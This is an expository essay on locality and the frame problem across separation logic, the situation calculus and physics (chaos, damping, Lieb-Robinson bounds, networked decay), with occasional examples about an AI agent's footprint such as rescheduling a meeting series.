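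Neither rule replaces the other. The star lets a program hold a pointer into the frame as long as someone proves that the program never uses it, while ▷ requires no proof about what the program does but forbids it to hold the pointer. An AI agent is closer to the ▷ case, since nobody can prove in advance which of its tools it will leave unused.

Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues concede that, strictly speaking, their principles "do not hold of any real system". They survey common departures from these principles and show that some are much worse than others.

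| What the system permits | Example | Can code change unreachable memory? | Can unreachable memory influence code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning numbers into pointers | Many C programs | Yes, since nothing is unreachable any more | Yes |
| Turning pointers into numbers | The default hashCode function in Java | No | Yes |
| Handing out memory with its old contents | Buffer.allocUnsafe in Node.js | Only if old pointers in it still work, which they don't in Node.js | Yes |
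| Reusing a small set of block identifiers | Tagging schemes with 2, 4 or 16 tags | Possibly, if two blocks share a tag | Yes |
| Running out of memory | Every real machine | No | Yes |

JavaScript belongs near the top of the table, although many people regard it as memory-safe. A script can look up a global variable by building its name as a string, so it may change variables whose names appear nowhere in its text.

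Integrity survives more of these departures than secrecy does. If programs can turn pointers into numbers, the address of a new block may depend on what else is in memory. A decoder inside a web browser could then allocate a block, look at its address and perhaps infer which site the user is visiting. The paper proves that unreachable blocks keep their contents in this setting, but those blocks may influence the decoder's result in any way, including whether it finishes. In practice, a loss of secrecy can also lead to a loss of integrity, because code that learns a password may use it to change what the password protects.

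### Claims that something can happen

Bug-finding tools need to show that a bug can occur, because warnings about crashes that can't happen waste programmers' time. Azalea Raad and colleagues developed incorrectness separation logic for such tools. In this logic, [p] c [q] means that every state satisfying q can be reached by running c from some state satisfying p.

Disposing of a cell is a local action, yet framing it in this logic can prove a falsehood. Lee and Nakazawa (2025), in *Relative Completeness of Incorrectness Separation Logic*, retell the example that Raad and colleagues used. The command free(x) disposes of cell x, and the triple

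[x ↦ −] free(x) [emp]

is true, since any state with an empty heap can result from freeing a cell that was there before. Now add x ↦ − as the frame:

[x ↦ − * x ↦ −] free(x) [emp * x ↦ −].

No state satisfies the precondition, which would make an ordinary triple vacuously true. But this triple is true only if every state in which only cell x is active can be reached from a state satisfying the precondition. Many such end states exist, and none can be reached this way, so the triple is false.

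The problem arises because the frame fits beside the program's memory after the command but not before it. Raad and colleagues fix this by recording the freed cell with an assertion, written here as x ↦ freed, which means that the program still owns cell x but the cell is no longer in use. The first triple becomes [x ↦ −] free(x) [x ↦ freed]. Adding the same frame now gives the postcondition x ↦ freed * x ↦ −, which is as impossible as the precondition, so the resulting triple is trivially true. The drawback is that specifications must keep including cells that the program has freed.

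### Quantifying over allocators

Zilberstein and colleagues wanted one logic for proving programs correct and finding bugs, including in programs that make random choices. The nondeterministic allocator keeps the ordinary frame rule sound, but it doesn't preserve the claim that an outcome such as x = 1 is reachable.

Outcome Separation Logic treats allocation as non-local. It counts a triple as true only if the triple holds for every possible allocator, meaning any method of choosing a fresh address from the current state. An allocator may always take the lowest free address or choose at random, and it may use information hidden from the program, such as the operating system's settings. The claim that x = 1 is reachable is then already false on an empty heap, because some allocators never return 1.

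The proof that this makes the frame rule sound depends on a neat substitution. In simplified form, it goes as follows.

1. Suppose that a triple holds for c on a small heap h, whichever allocator the machine uses. Run c on h together with a frame h₁, using some allocator A.
2. Define a second allocator A′. On any heap g, it returns the address that A would return on g and h₁ together. That address is free in g, so A′ is a legitimate allocator.
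3. Running c on h with A′ therefore produces the same addresses as running c on h and h₁ with A.
4. The triple holds for the run with A′, because it holds for every allocator. It therefore also holds for the run with A, with h₁ added unchanged.

The frame still influences which address the program gets, but the proof treats that influence as a different choice of allocator, and a true triple holds whichever allocator is chosen.

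The logic also drops the requirement that a precondition cover every run. If a run needs cells that the precondition leaves out, the postcondition must allow any outcome for that run, and adding a frame doesn't change that. A bug-finding tool can therefore describe the one path that crashes and ignore the others.

The same frame rule works for probabilities. In one case study, three processes each broadcast a value over a network, and each broadcast fails 1 per cent of the time. Zilberstein and colleagues specify each broadcast by the cell it writes to, then combine the three specifications. They conclude that if two particular processes send the same value, the system reaches agreement with a probability of at least 0.99 cubed, or about 97 per cent.

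### When the star means independence

The star in that example still separates cells, but in probabilistic separation logic, which Gilles Barthe, Justin Hsu and Kevin Liao introduced in 2019, it expresses statistical independence. There p * r means that p and r hold of independent parts of the state, so knowing one part doesn't help you predict the other. This is useful in cryptography, where a proof may need to show that a message is independent of a secret. The frame rule then has to guarantee that r stays true and that the part of the state it describes stays independent of what the program has produced.

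Jereb and Simpson (2025), in *Safety, Relative Tightness and the Probabilistic Frame Rule*, give a short example of how this can go wrong. Toss a fair coin once and store the result, 0 or 1, in both X and Y. Then run X := X mod 2, which replaces X by its remainder on division by 2 and so leaves 0 and 1 as they were. If faults don't count against a triple, this one is true:

{true} X := X mod 2 {X is 0 or 1}.

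Suppose we add the frame "Y is 0 or 1". The assertion "true" mentions no variables, so it is independent of anything about Y, and the coin-toss state satisfies the new precondition. The new postcondition requires X and Y to be independent, but in this state they are always equal. The framed conclusion is therefore false, even though the command leaves this state unchanged.

Barthe, Hsu and Liao blocked such inferences by adding two side conditions to the usual one about modified variables. The precondition must guarantee a value for every variable that the program reads before writing to it, and the postcondition may mention only certain variables, which depend on what the program reads and writes.

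Jereb and Simpson removed both side conditions by making triples fault-avoiding, as they are for heaps. In their version a state may leave some variables without a value, and reading such a variable is a fault. The assertion "true" holds even in the state where no variable has a value. The command faults in that state, so the triple above is false. For the triple to be true, its precondition must mention X, for instance by requiring X to have a value. The framed precondition then requires X and Y to be independent at the start, which rules out the coin-toss state.

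This safety guarantee implies a property they call relative tightness. Once we know the part of the starting state that the precondition mentions, knowing the rest gives us no further information about the part of the final state that the postcondition mentions. The frame rule then follows in its original form. They have a sound rule but not a full logic. Jereb has checked that the cryptographic examples from the 2019 work carry over, but only under the earlier restrictions on programs. Finding a proof system for unrestricted programs is still an open problem.

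### Building the frame into the triple

Security claims often compare several runs of a program. For example, a program doesn't leak a password if any two runs with different passwords and the same public inputs give the same public outputs. *Hyper Separation Logic* (Gospodinov, Müller and Dardinier, 2026) extends separation logic to claims about sets of runs and shows that the frame rule fails again. One example again uses free(x). On an empty heap every run ends in an error, so a triple stating this would be true. If the frame then adds cell x, the command succeeds and the claim is false.

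They consider three remedies. The first is to fix a list of inference rules and prove that the whole list is sound, but adding a rule that is sound by itself can still make the system unsound. The second, quantifying over allocators, handles allocation but not errors like the one above. They choose the third, which some logics for single runs already use, and count a triple as true only if it stays true when any admissible frame is added.

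The frame rule then holds more or less by definition, but for every other rule of the logic, someone has to prove that its conclusions hold under every frame. Gospodinov and colleagues make these proofs easier by showing that it is enough to check frames that describe one run at a time. They also need to restrict what a frame can assert. For example, it may not assert that some run exists, because the command might run forever and leave no final state to match.

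Their first definition was also too strict. It rejected the claim that if x is active in some starting state, then free(x) can succeed from there, because the set of starting states may also contain one in which x is the address of a cell in the frame, and freeing that cell destroys the frame. To make the logic accept such obviously correct claims, they had to add a special category of "unknown" states for runs that access memory they don't own.

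Applying the same definition to the runs of an AI agent would make the frame rule hold for agents too, but it would not show that even one useful specification of an agent is true in the required sense.

### Adding the missing quantity to the state

Several of these repairs take something outside the specification that influenced the result, or was influenced by it, and make it part of what the program owns. Examples are the freed cell and the set of free addresses in Raza and Gardner's model. Finite memory can be treated the same way if programs own budgets.

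Let a state be a pair (h, n), where h is a heap and n is the number of cells that the owner may still allocate. To combine two states, take their heaps together and add their budgets. On a machine with 100 cells, two states combine only if their active cells and budgets come to at most 100 in total. Allocation faults if the budget is 0 and otherwise uses up one unit, while disposal gives one back. Writing credit(1) for a budget of one and no active cells, the specifications are

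{credit(1)} x := alloc() {x ↦ −}

{x ↦ −} dispose(x) {credit(1)}.

Both commands are local in this model. A program that owns a budget of 5 can always allocate its 5 cells, because any frame beside it has at most 95 cells and credits in total. The frame with 97 active cells, which made the fourth allocation fail, can no longer be combined with the program's state. Similarly, a department with its own share of a company's travel money can spend that share regardless of what other departments spend.

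Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues suggest a practical counterpart: capping the memory that an untrusted component may allocate. A component that uses up its allotment then learns nothing about how much memory the rest of the system is using. Without a cap, a Java program can measure the rest of the system's memory use by allocating until it gets an error, catching the error and trying again with a different amount.

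With budgets, somebody has to work out how much memory a program needs, which may depend on its input, and every caller has to own that much and pass it on. If a programmer changes a component internally so that it needs one more cell, its specification changes, and perhaps its callers' specifications do too. The frame rule was attractive because it let everyone else ignore such details.

Budgets also leave memory idle. Only 20 programs with a budget of 5 cells fit on the machine with 100 cells, even if they rarely need all 5 at once. A budget that exists only in a proof doesn't constrain a program that nobody has verified, so the operating system has to enforce it. Some quantities, such as the set of free addresses, can't be divided this way.

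The same treatment works for time if each step of a program uses up one credit. This limits the number of steps but not the running time in milliseconds, which still depends on what else the machine is doing. A program could guard against Rowhammer by also owning the memory rows next to those it uses and leaving them empty, which wastes the memory in them. But nobody would have thought to include neighbouring rows in a specification before Rowhammer was discovered.

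## Actions that change only the objects they name

Logical AI has a counterpart of locality that applies to blocks, trucks and boxes rather than memory cells. It comes from researchers who continued McCarthy and Hayes's project of describing actions in logic.

### One axiom for each fluent

McCarthy and Hayes posed the frame problem in a logic called the situation calculus. A situation is a history of actions, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from performing action a in situation s. A fluent takes a situation as its last argument, so on(x, z, s) means that block x is on block z in s. In 1991 Raymond Reiter proposed giving each fluent a single successor state axiom, which defines when the fluent is true after any action whatever. Ponomaryov and Soutchanski (2017), in *Progression of Decomposed Local-Effect Action Theories*, give this one for blocks, where move(x, y, z) moves x from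 y to z:

on(x, z, do(a, s)) ↔ ∃y (a = move(x, y, z)) ∨ (on(x, z, s) ∧ ¬∃y (a = move(x, z, y))).

After an action, x is on z if and only if either the action moved x there from some y, or x was already on z and the action did not move it away.

The axiom covers every action and only move appears on its right-hand side, so it already implies that painting a block leaves it where it was. With twenty actions and five hundred fluents, five hundred axioms replace the 10,000 statements that McCarthy and Hayes feared. But this works only if each axiom lists every action that can change its fluent. Reynolds could prove that the commands in his language leave other cells alone, whereas the situation calculus has to assume that the lists are complete. If whoever writes the axioms forgets that a robot can knock over a tower while cleaning the table, the logic will wrongly imply that the tower is still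 standing.

### Moving a block and driving a truck

*On First-Order Definability and Computability of Progression for Local-Effect Actions and Beyond* (Liu and Lakemeyer, 2009) defines an action as having local effects if it changes only facts about the objects named in its arguments. More exactly, if the successor state axiom for a fluent F(x) allows an action A(u) to make F(x) true or false, then every object in x must be among the arguments u, where x may stand for several objects. The axiom may add a condition φ(u, s), called a context formula, on when the change happens.

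The axiom for on passes this test, since x and z are both arguments of move. Liu and Lakemeyer's version of the blocks world also has the fluents clear(x), meaning that nothing is on top of x, and eh(x), meaning that x's height is even. The action move(A, B, C) can change only five facts: on(A, B), on(A, C), clear(B), clear(C) and eh(A). After the move, A is on C and not on B, B is clear and C is not, and A's height is even if and only if C's is odd. No fact about the other blocks changes, even if there are infinitely many blocks.

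This description is accurate only because a block must be clear before anyone can move it. If a robot could lift A with block D on top, D's height might change too, although the action doesn't name D.

Ponomaryov and Soutchanski give an example of an action that changes objects it does not name. The action drive(t, l₁, l₂) moves truck t from l₁ to l₂. Its arguments name only the truck and the two places, but it also changes the location of every box inside the truck, so it has non-local effects.

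Naming the boxes as well could fix this, but Ponomaryov and Soutchanski call that "awkward". An action in this logic has a fixed number of arguments, so driving with three boxes would be a different action from driving with four. Whoever orders the drive would also have to know what is in the truck, and dispatchers often don't. The boxes' contents move too, so they would also need naming. A general rule that whatever is inside the truck goes where the truck goes would make all this naming unnecessary.

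Deriving such indirect effects from general sentences is the ramification problem. Lin (2011), in *Compiling Causal Theories to Successor State Axioms and STRIPS-Like Systems*, describes a program that does this. Its user writes down the direct effects of each action, together with rules that apply whatever the action is. One such rule is that if x is in y and y is at l, this causes x to be at l. The new location of a box then follows in three steps:

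1. Driving directly causes the truck to be at l₂.
2. Driving has no effect on what is in the truck, so the box is still in it.
3. By the rule, the box is at l₂.

An ordinary "if … then" sentence would be too weak for the third step, because it would also be true if the box had stayed at l₁ and so were no longer in the truck. Lin's rules exclude this because they have a causal direction. The program then compiles everything into successor state axioms, but only for a finite list of objects that the user supplies in advance.

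Lin's other example is a large C program. The principle is simple, since changing a value through one pointer changes it for every pointer to the same location, but it is hard to list everything that changes. The aliases that made the rule of constancy fail are a case of the ramification problem, and y corresponds to the box.

### Updating a description of the world

Local effects help a robot that must keep an incomplete description of its surroundings current. In progression, the robot replaces its description after each action with one of the new situation, preserving everything it can still infer about the present and future. The alternative is to translate each question about the present back into a question about the starting situation, which becomes unmanageable after many actions.

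Fangzhen Lin and Reiter showed in 1997 that progression is not always possible in first-order logic, which can make claims about all objects or some object. The new description has to express that some arrangement of the old facts fitted the old description and that the action turned it into the present one. This claim ranges over whole relations, such as all the ways blocks could have been stacked, so in general it requires second-order logic, which has no complete proof procedure.

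If an action has local effects, it can change only a finite number of facts, so the robot can go through every combination of their old truth values. For move(A, B, C) there are five such facts, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. To get the new description, the robot fills each combination into a copy of the old description, joins the 32 copies with "or", and adds the effects of the move. Most of the copies are usually contradictory and can be removed. In Liu and Lakemeyer's example, the old description already determines the four facts about on and clear, so at most two copies remain.

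The update keeps general statements but adds exceptions to them. Suppose the old description contains "every block is clear", and the action may have changed whether A and B are clear. The statement becomes "every block other than A and B is clear", which is a finite sentence however many blocks there are. Liu and Lakemeyer proved that for local-effect actions such an update always exists in first-order logic and that a program can compute it.

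A truck may contain any number of boxes, so this method fails for driving. Liu and Lakemeyer handle driving with a wider class, the normal actions. An action is normal if all its effects depend only on fluents that it changes locally or not at all. Driving is normal because where a box ends up depends on whether it is in the truck, and driving doesn't change that. Their method also requires each statement about locations in the old description to give either a sufficient or a necessary condition for an object to be at a place.

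Liu and Claßen (2024), in *First-Order Progression beyond Local-Effect and Normal Actions*, go further and cover acyclic actions. In their example, dropping a box breaks everything in it if the box was on a shelf. What breaks therefore depends on the fluent *on*, which the drop also changes for objects it doesn't name, since the contents leave the shelf with the box. Their method works as long as such dependencies don't form a cycle, again with restrictions on the old description.

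*On the Size Complexity and Decidability of First-Order Progression* (Claßen and Liu, 2026) shows how large the new description can become. In the table below, n is the size of the old description, m is the size of the successor state axioms, c is the number of facts the action can change locally, and d is the length of the longest chain of dependencies. If the list of fluents and actions is fixed, c and d are bounded by a constant. The last column draws on Liu and Claßen (2025), *On Action Theories with Iterable First-Order Progression*.

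| Class of action | Example | Bound on the new size, up to a constant factor | Growth with fixed fluents and actions | Can the same method always handle the next action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local-effect | Moving a block | 2ᶜ(n + m) | Linear | Yes |
| Normal | Driving a truck | 2ᶜ(n + m)² | Quadratic | No |
| Acyclic | Dropping a box | 2ᶜ⁺ᵈ(n + m) | Linear | No |

Acyclic actions have a smaller bound than normal ones, even though they allow more complicated effects, because the method for acyclic actions requires that no statement in the old description link two non-locally changed fluents. With the same restriction, the bound for normal actions is also linear.

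These bounds apply to a single action, and they grow quickly over many actions. Each move can multiply the size of the description by up to 2ᶜ, so ten block moves can multiply it by up to 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion. Liu and Lakemeyer avoid this growth for descriptions that consist of general rules and don't claim that some unnamed object exists, provided that the axioms are similarly simple. For normal and acyclic actions, the updated description may also lack the simple form that the next update needs. Liu and Claßen solved this problem for a large class of theories by also allowing descriptions that join statements of the simple form with "or".

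### Names and ownership

A local-effect action can change only the objects named in its arguments. Separation logic is more permissive, because it lets a command change anything the command owns. O'Hearn's procedure for deleting a tree receives only the address of the root, yet it disposes of every cell in the tree. The procedure is still local, because its precondition covers the whole tree. The truck could be specified in the same way, with a precondition that describes the truck and whatever is in it. The frame would then be everything outside the truck, and nobody would need to list the boxes.

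The test of names also depends heavily on the choice of fluents. If a description records where the truck is and what is in it, but not where the boxes are, then driving changes only a fact about the truck and counts as local-effect. But the drive also moves the boxes inside, so a customer who asks where her parcel is will get a different answer afterwards.

An action with local effects changes only objects it names, but whether it is possible can depend on any object in the world, because a context formula may refer to all of them. *Bounded Situation Calculus Action Theories* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and Patrizi, 2015) describes a warehouse where a robot can move an item to a new place only if no object of any kind is there. The action names the item and two places and changes only the item's location, so it has local effects. But an unnamed crate in the new place makes the action impossible,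 just as a second token blocked the Petri-net transition. Including the empty place in the footprint solves the problem here too, but this is less practical for a context formula such as "no alarm is ringing anywhere", since the footprint would have to include every alarm. Local effects therefore guarantee only the part of the frame property that says the action leaves the rest of the world unchanged.

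Before a local-effect action runs, a reasoner can determine, without looking at the world, which facts the action might change. For move(A, B, C), the five facts that might change follow from the axioms and the three names. The precondition for deleting a tree is also known in advance, but which cells it covers depends on the heap. To find out whether cell 42 is one of them, the reasoner has to follow the pointers from the root.

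### A meeting in a series

De Giacomo and colleagues describe a phone directory in which each entry has a name, a number and a photo. The action deleteName(Ann), which resembles an everyday office command, removes every entry under Ann's name, whatever the number and photo, so it changes facts about objects it doesn't name.

Suppose now that the budget review takes place every Thursday at two, and the agent's tool call to move it to three moves the whole series. If the calendar stores each week's review as a separate entry, the call resembles driving the truck, because it names one meeting and moves them all. If the calendar stores the series as a single record and works out the weekly meetings from it, the call changes one fact about one named object, so its effects are local. The employee's Thursdays change in the same way in both cases. The call could also look the same if the review were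 a single meeting, and then no one could tell from its arguments alone how many meetings will move.

For the single record, a specification in separation logic might be

{series ↦ Thursdays 2 pm} c {series ↦ Thursdays 3 pm}.

Friday's planning meeting can still be in the frame, but next week's review can't, because it is part of the record that the agent changes. If the employee meant to move only this week's review, the frame rule doesn't wrongly imply that next week's is unchanged. She could find the mistake by reading the specification, but she has probably seen only the meeting's name and new time.

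The series also makes the agent depend on more of the calendar. If the calendar refuses to move a series when any of the new hours is taken, a colleague's dentist appointment at three on one Thursday next spring blocks the whole change. The test of names does not cover this dependence, because the appointment affects only whether the move succeeds. In separation logic, the footprint grows from one free hour to three o'clock on every Thursday for as long as the series lasts. If the series has no end date, no other agent working at the same time could have a separate footprint that includes three o'clock on any future Thursday.

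## How far physical effects spread

Physics determines the footprint of a physical action, such as how far a heater's warmth or a drill's noise spreads. No one sets that boundary the way a programmer sets the boundary of a calendar entry by deciding what each record contains.

### The speed of light

No influence travels faster than light, so an action that starts now can't change anything farther than ct away within the next t seconds, where c is about 300,000 kilometres per second. Nothing that far away can affect the action during that time either. This strict bound means that both halves of locality hold for every physical action, without anyone having to check.

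The Earth is too small for the light-speed limit to help. Its diameter is about 12,700 kilometres, which light covers in 12,700 / 300,000 ≈ 0.04 seconds. If an action lasts one second, the guaranteed frame starts about 300,000 kilometres away, more than three quarters of the way to the Moon. *Isolation and folk physics* (Elga, 2005) points out that this limit alone doesn't rule out that what a rock on your desk does in the next second depends on whether someone on the other side of the world is blinking now.

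The blink makes no visible difference to the rock, for two reasons. First, forces from far away are either tiny or nearly constant. Nuclear forces fade beyond the scale of an atom, and few large objects carry much electric charge. Gravity reaches far, but the large masses around us don't suddenly move. Second, a tiny difference in force changes the paths of the rock's molecules but is very unlikely to change what the rock visibly does. Elga stresses that this assurance is conditional. A supernova on the far side of the Earth would affect the rock in less than a second.

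A useful footprint for a physical action therefore has to leave out effects that become too small to matter, which works only if those effects stay small.

### Small differences that grow

In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz studied a simplified model of convection, the rising and sinking of air. Even the smallest error in the model's starting state eventually made the system unpredictable. This sensitive dependence on initial conditions is characteristic of chaos. If the atmosphere behaves the same way, switching on a heater today may change where it rains next month.

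Judt (2018), in *Insights into Atmospheric Predictability through Global Convection-Permitting Model Simulations*, measured how fast differences grow in a global weather model with cells roughly 4 kilometres across. Judt simulated the same 20 days of weather twice, adding random noise of about 0.01 degrees to the temperatures in the second run. The difference between the runs, measured as energy, at first doubled in less than an hour, and between the third and tenth days it doubled about every 39 hours. By the fifth day it had spread through the entire troposphere, the layer of air where weather happens. After 17 days the two runs differed as much as two random days from the same season would. Only one pair of runs was long enough to show this, so Judt puts the limit of prediction more loosely at two to three weeks.

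Early growth can be even faster. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), Selz and Craig started from perturbations a thousandth the size of the uncertainty in ordinary forecasts. In their most detailed conventional model, the energy of the differences in wind grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, doubling every 43 minutes on average. Since energy depends on the square of speed, the differences in wind speed grew about 300-fold.

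Selz and Craig also tested six machine-learning weather models, and none of them reproduced this growth in a physically consistent way. Some showed no fast growth. In others the growth came from numerical noise, which in two cases disappeared when the model ran on a different kind of processor. Someone who used one of the models without fast growth to estimate a small action's footprint would underestimate it.

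All these figures come from simulations, since nobody can run the real atmosphere twice. Both experiments also disturbed the air everywhere at once, so they don't show how quickly a disturbance in one place reaches another. *Predictability and Error Growth Dynamics in Cloud-Resolving Models* gives some idea of that speed. Within one to two hours, errors in its simulations were growing far from the initial perturbations. Sound waves, which travel about 1,200 kilometres in an hour, and gravity waves (ripples that buoyancy drives through the air) had carried them there.

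Making an action gentler does little to contain its effects. At the initial growth rates Judt found, halving the disturbance delays them by less than an hour. In 1969 Lorenz argued that some flows can't be predicted beyond a certain time, however small the initial error, because errors grow faster at smaller scales. Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* explains that forecasters therefore can't double the range of a forecast by halving the size of the grid boxes. If the first halving adds 3.5 days to a 7-day forecast, and each further halving adds half as much as the one before, the forecast will never extend past 14 days.

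We are less sure that the real atmosphere has such an absolute limit on prediction than that it is chaotic. According to *The real butterfly effect*, it is still unknown whether the standard equations of fluid flow imply one, although simulations and records of past forecasts suggest it. Even without such a limit, ordinary chaos can give a small action a large footprint.

Chaos does leave some facts about the frame intact. Elga describes a "Brownian amplifier", in which a speck of dust floats in a sealed glass container. Every ten minutes the device beeps if the speck last moved right and whistles if it last moved left. If someone moves a one-pound rock on the Moon by one foot, the sequence of sounds will soon be completely different from what it would have been. But predicting the next sound would require an impossibly detailed description of everything for miles around, so whatever happens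 to the rock, the best anyone can do is treat the device as a fair coin. Moving the rock can therefore make "the device will beep at noon" false, but not "the device has a 50 per cent chance of beeping at noon".

Weather is similar. The differences between Judt's runs stopped growing once they were as large as the normal variation for the season. A small disturbance should therefore change which days are wet, but not make the season as a whole wetter.

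### Effects that fade

Most everyday disturbances fade. A swing comes to rest and the sound of a drill dies away within a few walls, because friction turns their energy into heat. Engineers call this damping. The heat itself continues to spread, reaching farther as time passes.

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, imagines a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms insulate well, but the partitions that divide each room into cubicles insulate poorly. At first every cubicle has a different temperature. After several hours the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building has nearly the same temperature.

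To describe this mathematically, Simon lists the rate at which heat flows between each pair of cubicles per degree of temperature difference. The rates are large within a room and are at most a small number ε between rooms. He calls such a system nearly decomposable. In the short run, each part behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run it depends on them only in aggregate, so one thermometer per room is enough to predict what happens next.

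Suppose the building has ten equal rooms, and someone runs a heater until one room is 1 degree warmer, then switches it off. An hour later the other rooms have hardly changed. A week later all ten rooms are 0.1 degrees warmer, because the heat can't leave the building. The heater's footprint is one room after an hour and the whole building after a week, so a specification based on near-decomposability has to include a time limit.

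A similar limitation applies to a famous result from quantum physics. Physicists model some materials as a lattice, a grid of particles that each interact with their neighbours. These models have no built-in speed of light, so a disturbance at one point can in principle affect every other point at once. In 1972 Elliott Lieb and Derek Robinson proved that the models still obey an approximate speed limit. If the interactions have bounded strength and short range, there is a speed v such that, at distance d and time t, the effect is at most

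C e^(−a(d − vt)),

where C and a are positive constants. Beyond the distance vt, the bound shrinks exponentially. If a is 1 per lattice site, then ten sites beyond vt it is C/22,000. *Lieb-Robinson Bounds and Quasi-locality for the Dynamics of Many-Body Quantum Systems* (2010) calls this property quasi-locality, because some effect always gets ahead of the limit. *Much Ado About Something* (2011) describes the bound as useful for estimating both the speed of a disturbance and the size of the part that travels faster.

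Unlike the speed of light, v depends on the material and can be low enough to make the bound informative. But the bound doesn't require effects to fade within the distance vt, which grows until it covers the whole lattice.

### Influence in a network

Qu, Wierman and Li (2019), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, derive a bound that covers an unlimited future. They consider networks of nodes that make decisions, such as roads whose traffic lights respond to queues. Each node has a state (how many cars are waiting) and an action (which lights are green), and it earns a reward at every time step. They make three assumptions:

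- A node's next state depends only on its own action and on the current states of itself and its neighbours.
- A node chooses its action by looking only at its own state.
- Every reward lies between 0 and some maximum r̄.

Later rewards count for less. A reward t steps in the future has a weight of γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Let Qᵢ be the weighted total that node i can expect from a given starting situation. The network has the exponential decay property if, for any two starting situations that agree on every node within κ steps of node i,

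|Qᵢ − Qᵢ′| ≤ cρ^(κ+1),

where Qᵢ and Qᵢ′ are the totals for the two situations, c is a constant and ρ is less than 1.

The three assumptions imply this property with ρ = γ. In each time step, influence spreads no further than a node's neighbours, so a difference at nodes more than κ edges from node i can't affect i's rewards before time κ + 1. From then on, each reward can differ by at most r̄. The total difference is at most r̄γ^(κ+1) + r̄γ^(κ+2) + …, which equals r̄γ^(κ+1)/(1 − γ). This gives c = r̄/(1 − γ).

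The argument doesn't require disturbances to fade. In an epidemic, one of Qu and colleagues' examples, infection passes between neighbours and may eventually reach everyone. The bound still holds because a distant node falls ill late, and late rewards have little weight. The bound depends heavily on the discount factor. If r̄ is 1 and γ is 0.5, ignoring everything more than 4 steps away changes Qᵢ by less than 0.1. If γ is 0.9, the cutoff κ must be at least 43 steps for the bound to guarantee a change that small.

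People who want an agent to leave something alone usually care whether it changes at all, whether now or next year, so the bound needs a source of decay other than discounting. Qu and colleagues show that ρ can be as low as γμ if the probabilities of a node's states and actions approach their long-run values at a rate of μ per step, regardless of the network's starting state. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (2020) drops discounting and proves that if the interactions between nodes are limited in strength, the effect of a disturbance on the states of distant nodes falls exponentially with distance. This result is closer to a bound on an agent's footprint because it limits changes to the nodes themselves.

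Distance here means the number of links between two nodes, so two thermostats in different cities are neighbours if a telephone line connects them.

### An approximate frame rule

Decay of this kind suggests a weaker version of the frame rule. Suppose that a state consists of numerical readings, such as temperatures, which would stay constant if nobody did anything. For an assertion r and a tolerance ε, let r^ε be true of every state whose readings are all within ε of some state that satisfies r. If r is "the storeroom is at 20 degrees" and ε is 0.05, then r^ε is "the storeroom is between 19.95 and 20.05 degrees". The approximate rule is:

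If {p} c {q} holds, then {p * r} c {q^δ * r^ε} also holds, provided that adding the frame never makes c fault, c changes no reading in the frame by more than ε, and the frame changes no reading in c's own result by more than δ.

The proof follows the one for the exact rule, with "within ε" in place of "unchanged". Locality has two halves, so there are two tolerances. One covers a heater's slight effect on the storeroom, and the other covers the slight effect of a cold storeroom on how warm the heater can make its own room. If both tolerances are 0, the result is the ordinary frame rule.

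Suppose a long row of rooms has a heater in the first room. Turning the heater on warms that room by 1 degree and each further room by one fifth as much as the room before it. Unlike Simon's building, this one loses heat through its outside walls. (The ratio would be one fifth if each room lost heat to the outdoors 3.2 times as easily as to either neighbour.) Suppose also that nobody minds a change of up to 0.05 degrees.

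| Room | Change from one heater | In the footprint at a tolerance of 0.05? | Change from 100 heaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (with the heater) | 1 | Yes | 100 |
| Second | 0.2 | Yes | 20 |
| Third | 0.04 | No | 4 |
| Fourth | 0.008 | No | 0.8 |
| Fifth | 0.0016 | No | 0.16 |

With one heater, the footprint covers the first two rooms, and the third room is in the frame. The last column shows the effect of installing 100 such heaters in the first room, one after another, if their effects add up. Each installation satisfies the same specification and changes the third room's temperature by less than the tolerance, but together they warm it by 4 degrees, 80 times the tolerance.

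Exact frames compose without loss. If each of 100 commands leaves a cell unchanged, the cell is unchanged after all of them, and nobody has to count the commands. With approximate frames, the errors add up. If one action keeps r true to within ε₁ and the next to within ε₂, all we know is that r holds to within ε₁ + ε₂. Someone has to track this total, which may include errors from actions by people who don't know about each other.

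Giving each action a smaller share of the tolerance can keep the total small, much as programs can own shares of a finite memory. To keep 100 heaters within 0.05 degrees, each may change the frame by at most 0.0005 degrees. The footprint then grows from two rooms to five, because the sixth room changes by only 0.00032 degrees. It grows by only three rooms because the effect decays exponentially. But somebody has to know in advance roughly how many actions there will be.

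The combined effect of many actions also depends on where they take place. If every room in an endless row has a heater, the heaters beyond a given room's two immediate neighbours warm it by 0.04 + 0.008 + 0.0016 + … = 0.05 degrees from each side. The total is 0.1 degrees, even though there are infinitely many heaters. In a row, only two rooms lie at any given distance. In a network where the number of nodes grows fivefold with each step outward, that growth would cancel a decay to one fifth per step, and the sum would have no limit. An exponential bound for each pair of nodes is therefore not enough to show that many scattered actions have a small combined effect.

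In the sums so far, a deviation stays the same size until the next action. Suppose instead that it is multiplied by a factor L between actions, and that each action adds 0.04 degrees to the third room. If L is ½, because people use the heater briefly and half the extra warmth escapes before the next use, the deviation never exceeds 0.08 degrees. If L is 1, it grows in proportion to the number of actions. If L is 2, ten actions produce a deviation 1,023 times as large as the first one. So in a system that amplifies differences, an approximate frame is valid only for a short time, however small the initial tolerance.

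### Which systems damp and which amplify

The decay assumption is reasonable for heat in a building that loses some of it outdoors, for vibrations in a floor and for most objects on a desk. It fails for the weather within a few days. For many other systems, whether it holds depends on their condition. An infection dies out if each case causes fewer than one further case on average, and spreads if each causes more than one. A dropped match burns a few blades of wet grass, but it may burn down a forest in a dry summer. A specification can therefore give dropping a match a small footprint only if the precondition requires wet ground, just as the specification for moving a meeting must require that the new hour is free.

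A small effect can still matter if it crosses a threshold. In the heater example, the third room warms by 0.04 degrees, too little for anyone to notice. But if the room contains a thermostat that is 0.02 degrees away from switching off a boiler, the whole building may cool down. Elga calls such devices "detector-like". They respond strongly to one kind of influence, often from far away, and are unaffected by nearly everything else. This makes them easier to specify than the weather. A light sensor reacts to light and not to a heater, so one only has to find the detectors that respond to the kind of change an action makes. An office has many detectors, including people, smoke alarms and motion sensors.

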